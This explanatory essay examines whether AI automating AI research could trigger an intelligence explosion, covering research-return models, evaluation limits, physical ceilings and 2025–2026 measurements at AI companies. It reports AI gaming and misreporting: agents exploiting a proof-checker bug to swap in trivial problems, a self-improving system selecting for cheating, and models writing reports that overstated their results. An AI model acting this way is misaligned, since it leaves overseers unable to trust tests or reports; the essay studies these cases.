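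A rough calculation shows how such a small share could matter. Suppose r is 7 for chips, as Davidson once estimated, and 0.8 for software, so that software progress on its own would slow down. If AI does 5 percent of chip research, doubling the AI workforce might raise research effort on chips by a twentieth of a doubling. Chips would add 0.05 × 7 = 0.35 to the loop, for a total of 1.15, which is enough for acceleration. The better chips still have to be manufactured, so this loop would be slower than one through software alone.

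The six-year simulation starts with software research fully automated, which removes the weak links that matter most for AI companies. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. As Chan and colleagues point out, this shows what is possible in principle, but nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will hold back the rest. The hard tasks may also differ between fields. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones proposes measuring the "marginal returns to intelligence" and linking AI test results to the opportunities for faster progress in each field.

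Even fully automated work can be hard to divide among many researchers. If λ is 0.6 in the Jones equation, a million times as many researchers make progress about 4,000 times as fast, and doubling their number always helps by the same proportion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible, because extra researchers help only if they can work on different useful tasks at the same time and then combine the results, and at some point there are no more separate tasks to hand out. The paper still describes a technological explosion as the probable result of automating research. Economists have tested these models on research workforces that grew by a few percent a year, so there is little evidence about what a sudden millionfold increase would do.

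### Data and the evaluation problem

AI companies have trained their models largely on text from the internet. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of this text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Models can write more text, but models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output tend to stop improving or get worse.

Filtering works well where a computer can check the answers, which is why progress has been quickest in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Suppose a model solves a difficult problem in 1 percent of its attempts. In 500 attempts, it will succeed about five times on average. A reliable checker can pick out these solutions, and training on them makes the model more likely to succeed next time. If the checker also accepts 1 percent of the wrong answers, about five of those get through too, so about half the new training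 data is wrong.

AI research is fairly well suited to trial and error. An AI agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improves, as long as it has enough chips. In biology, the equivalent test may take months and give an unclear result. An AI could therefore become extremely good at improving AI software while progress in medicine still depended on slow experiments.

The evaluation problem that Genewein and colleagues describe affects even AI research. Developers need tests that measure general ability, give frequent feedback and still work when AI systems are better than the people who write the tests. AI systems are already mastering new tests faster than researchers can create them. Once the systems are clearly superhuman, researchers can no longer compare the systems' work with a human solution.

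Strong AI systems also search for weaknesses in the tests. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread, and other agents used it on problems they had not solved. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not impose penalties. A self-improving system with such a bug in its tests would select for better cheating, as the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes did.

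Genewein and colleagues suggest two ways to produce harder tests quickly. AI systems could set problems for each other or compete directly, as chess programs do, but it is unclear how to measure general intelligence this way. Developers could instead judge AI by open-ended results, such as scientific discoveries. These are harder to fake, but they come rarely, so feedback on each round of improvement would take longer.

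A more basic worry is that AI may be unable to form new concepts. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as is used today, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation. People developed those concepts over centuries by observing and testing the world. If AI has to do the same, the speed of physical experiments will limit how fast it can test its theories, even if it can propose them at digital speed.

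No one has run this experiment, and a model that could make its own observations might do better than one that only reads. The barrier would also limit individual systems more than large groups. Millions of fast AI researchers could make a lot of progress with the concepts people already have.

### The distance to the ceilings

Every form of AI progress eventually meets a limit, but the limits on algorithms, chips, energy and intelligence are separate, so reaching one does not mean that AI is close to the others.

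For a few algorithms, mathematicians have proved a limit on further improvement. Any method that sorts 1,000 items by comparing two at a time needs at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, a standard method, needs at most 8,977, so a better method of this kind could reduce that maximum by only about 5 percent. Nobody has proved a similar minimum for training an AI system. The main estimate is Davidson and Houlden's guess, based on human learning, that software has between six and 16 years of progress left at recent rates.

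Chips face engineering limits well before they reach the physical ones. Genewein and colleagues highlight the time it takes to move data between memory and processors, and between the thousands of chips in a large training run. If a system spends 80 percent of its time moving data, infinitely fast arithmetic would make it only 1.25 times as fast. New kinds of memory or connections could move data faster, but only up to a point, because no signal can travel more than 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. A message therefore takes at least a millionth of a second to cross a data centre 300 metres wide.

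Physics also sets a minimum for the energy computing uses. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. A chip that draws 700 watts and performs 10^15 operations a second uses about 240 million times that much energy per operation. The real gap is smaller, since each operation erases many bits. If it erases 1,000, the chip is still about 240,000 times above the minimum. Shortages of electricity or money are likely to restrict AI long before Landauer's principle does. These shortages matter most if progress depends on building ever more data centres, and much less if it comes from better algorithms on existing chips.

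AIXI, a hypothetical agent devised by Hutter, is the theoretical ceiling on intelligence. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. No computer can run AIXI because the calculation would never finish, so practical systems can only approximate it. The theory does not establish how close they could get with a given amount of computing.

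On some tasks, the limit to what intelligence can achieve may be much lower. Even the most intelligent possible agent would predict the roll of a fair die correctly only one time in six. Genewein and colleagues expect that even a superintelligent AI could not simulate the weather or a new organism precisely over long periods. In such cases, more intelligence soon stops helping, and the only way to learn more is to wait and measure what happens.

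## What has been measured inside AI research, 2025–2026

AI companies now use AI throughout their research, so people can look for the feedback loop directly. Since 2025, the companies and outside evaluators have reported how much of this research AI does, how quickly models are improving and how well AI handles research problems by itself.

### How much of the work AI does

According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's approved code that AI writes rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026. They also cite a more demanding measure, the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic put this at 1 percent in March 2026 and 26 percent in August.

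These shares could correspond to very different speed-ups. If AI took over 26 percent of the old work and did it instantly, people would still have 74 percent left, and research would go 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. If AI also helped people do the rest in half the time, research would go 2.7 times as fast. But AI may also do extra work that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as additional tests and charts. In that case its share could reach 26 percent without research going any faster.

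In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI looked at tasks that researchers gave its agents and that would take a person two to four hours. It estimated that the agents completed 46 percent of these tasks without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. The rate varied widely between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs finished models.

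A success rate of 46 percent can save or waste a researcher's time, depending on how long it takes to instruct the agent and check its work. Suppose a task takes three hours without an agent, and the researcher has to do it from scratch if the agent fails. If instructing and checking take 20 minutes, the task takes the researcher an average of 0.33 + 0.54 × 3 = 1.95 hours, making the work about 1.5 times as fast. If they take an hour and a half, the average is 3.1 hours, slightly worse than not using an agent. The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers delegate. They may lower it by giving agents harder work as the agents improve, or raise it by learning to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

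OpenAI had described some of its methods in an earlier report, published in September with the same main title. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out uncertain cases. Of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half had needed at least one human intervention. Automatic tests can also overstate success. METR reports in one of its *Notes* that the people who maintain software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.

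The use of agents at OpenAI has grown even faster than their success rates. Before June 2026, agents worked fewer hours than the company's research staff. By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. The median researcher was then using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and by the November report this had reached $2,400. These figures measure inputs, though, and higher spending on agents does not necessarily produce more research.

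OpenAI also found that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. The company's computing power had grown too, so agents may not account for the whole increase. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what agents wrote. OpenAI expects the speedup in overall progress to be smaller than the increase in these measures, because people will spend more and more of their time on tasks that agents cannot do.

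In August, OpenAI restricted research on models in the class of Astra, its newest at the time, to more secure environments. Over the following week, the number of chips doing reinforcement learning on these models fell by 59 percent, but work on other models made up for about 85 percent of that decline. Researchers evidently had other uses for the chips, which fits the view that computing power limits AI research. This evidence is indirect, and one week of data cannot show how large the effect is.

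### From more code to faster research

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had before AI. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive.

How much extra code raises research output depends on how well it can make up for a shortage of other work, such as choosing ideas and interpreting results. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, people keep spending the same share of their time on coding. Eight times the code then doubles output if that share is a third, since the cube root of 8 is 2. Output rises 2.8-fold if the share is half and 1.2-fold if it is a tenth.

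If extra code cannot replace any other work, a researcher who used to spend half the day coding could at most double their output, by spending the whole day on the rest of the job. Doubling output would require only twice as much code, so most of an eightfold increase in code would add little.

Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. One reader of his post suggested that the extra code might go into testing product ideas. Now that code is easier to produce, people can test more ideas, but they may still find good ones about as often as before.

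### The pace of progress at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, a small team from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic investigating whether the models themselves were improving faster, which can't be determined by counting code or completed tasks. The team had access to internal data and conducted about 15 interviews with staff. It reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

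The main public measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

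METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If progress became 1.9 times as fast, 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast.

AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Lorica also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may reveal little about more complicated work.

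Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying it could help other developers move faster. Even METR staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

In an August report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The difference between 1.9 and 2 is much smaller than the error in any of these measurements, and matters mainly because companies use such thresholds to decide when to take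 precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Some experts had expected a smaller effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, and otherwise no change of pace, but he thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

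In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of notes begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist gives AI labour a much smaller role and suggests that Anthropic may have gained from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier 90 percent acceleration in the industry's best scores to April 2024, around the time that companies began to rely more on reinforcement learning and reasoning models. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's models were behind that change, and Anthropic's showed no speed-up until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. AI agents were too weak to have caused the first speed-up.

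METR also thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, so the disagreement is mostly about 2026. Future data could help settle it. If a better training method caused the change, Anthropic's progress should continue at a steady, higher rate. If AI labour caused it, the rate should keep rising as AI takes over more of the work.

### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

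Pretraining is the stage in which developers train a language model to predict text, before it learns to answer questions or write programs on request. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. If the model is typically as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely words, its perplexity is 4 and its loss is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39.

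In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted the data with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. The data available at the end of 2025 would have shown no break.

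Under the usual scaling laws, steady growth in computing power should instead have made loss fall more and more slowly, because each further reduction of the same size needs a larger multiple of computing power.

OpenAI may have been catching up. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Suppose that ordinary research allows loss to fall by 0.05 a year, but a company cannot use any of that research for two years. Its loss stays flat and then drops by 0.10 within a few months, even though the pace of research has not changed.

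This explanation does not require AI to have contributed anything. It predicts that the steep fall in loss will end once OpenAI has used up the backlog of ideas and computing power. If loss keeps falling as quickly through several more generations of models, catching up will become a much weaker explanation. gw presents it only as the default hypothesis, to be kept unless another explains the evidence better.

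The test sample is also all code from one company. If AI wrote much of that code, newer models trained on similar code could have an advantage that would not carry over to other text.

Even a lasting speedup in the decline of loss might not mean an equal speedup in ability. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. It also falls over time, but he points out that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. That stage can make a large difference. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149.

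### Controlled tests

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) describes the best-known experiment on AI and programming. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to reduce their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 percent.

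METR began collecting more data in August 2025, when the tools had improved. Developers who returned from the first experiment took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, but both estimates were uncertain enough to include no effect. The experiment had also become harder to run because many developers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the results may understate the gain. The results also don't cover today's much stronger agents, and maintaining open-source projects is different work from training frontier models.

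The gap between what developers believed and what happened still matters, because companies often ask their staff how much AI helps them. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised one such survey for its small sample and insufficiently detailed questions, and noted that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

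Other experiments test whether AI can do research by itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and that the models had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that AI can invent one.

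The comparison was demanding because Epoch AI chose a method that had already worked, whereas most ideas human researchers try don't work. An ordinary researcher with the same budget might also have fallen far short. But an intelligence explosion through software would need AI to make such discoveries regularly, so the low scores still show a weakness in those two models.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that people had already investigated in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but the outcome suggests that deciding what would count as a convincing answer was harder than writing and running the experiments.

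AI has done better on some problems with a clear measure of success. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have beaten human experts on one AI safety research problem and, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas will work. One automated system generated ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

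Fewer and fewer tests can tell strong models apart. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. This problem also affects the scores METR used for its Anthropic estimate, because models are approaching the maximum on a growing number of the tests behind them.

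### What AI researchers expect

Since 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues have surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences several times, asking how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion is to be broadly correct. The argument is that if AI does nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. In 2016, 12 percent thought the argument quite likely to be broadly correct, 17 percent thought it likely and 21 percent gave it about an even chance. The other half thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. Opinion had changed little by 2023, when a small majority gave the argument an even chance or better.

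Small changes in wording can produce very different answers in these surveys. In 2023, the median forecast for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, but the median for the full automation of every occupation was 2116. The surveys are good evidence that AI researchers were divided, but much weaker evidence about what will happen.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research. After that point their predictions diverged. Researchers at leading AI companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks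 from AI.

The sample was small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some found through papers on self-improvement and others through personal recommendations, so people already interested in the subject were more likely to take part. Researchers at AI companies may be less sceptical because they see stronger models, or because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join those companies.

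Many of those interviewed also expected the evidence to become harder to see. Seventeen thought companies or governments would increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. They mentioned the shortage of chips and the advantage of hiding such systems from competitors. Others thought companies would have to release their best models because they need revenue and investors.

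The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues combines a review of the evidence with a joint statement. Its authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Hinton and Bengio. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years and think full automation in that time is a serious possibility. They tentatively extrapolate that by mid-2028 AI could complete research projects that take people months. They think the productivity gains from AI have not reached the level that would trigger an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it.

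Pachocki and Clark can see data that outsiders cannot, which gives their agreement some weight. They also work for companies that benefit when investors believe AI will soon be very powerful, though a warning about losing control of AI seems unlikely to attract customers. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth also co-wrote the paper, so it does not independently support their earlier estimates of r.

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research and how quickly their algorithms are improving. They also want to know how companies divide research spending between people, computing for experiments, and computing to run AI systems that do research. With those figures, economists could estimate the returns to research effort much more directly than they can from published papers and staff numbers.

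### The sceptics

The writer Ramez Naam put the sceptics' question in the title of a September 2026 essay, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* If AI is already doing a large share of the research, AI should be improving noticeably faster. The public data offer the sceptics considerable support. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers, and the industry's clearest change of pace came in 2024, before agents could do much research.

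Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures of progress and found that three had sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. The fourth, based on a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2, showed no such change, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. If so, part of the acceleration on other tests may reflect what developers chose to train for.

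The absence of an intelligence explosion so far is weak evidence that none will come. AI working under high-level supervision did only about 1 percent of Anthropic's research work in March 2026, so a self-improvement loop that depends on such work had barely started. Accelerating growth also looks much like steady growth at first.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it will end in superintelligence. They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do, and they want institutional reform and greater resilience to AI risks.

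That argument is strongest for hospitals, schools and governments, which take years to change how they work. It applies less to AI companies. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of agents roughly quadrupled in about three months, and one team stopped holding help sessions after attendance fell.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. The experiments by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues support this. AI research includes both kinds of task. A developer can measure whether a change lowers pretraining loss, but choosing which change is worth months of work and millions of dollars is much closer to an open-ended task.
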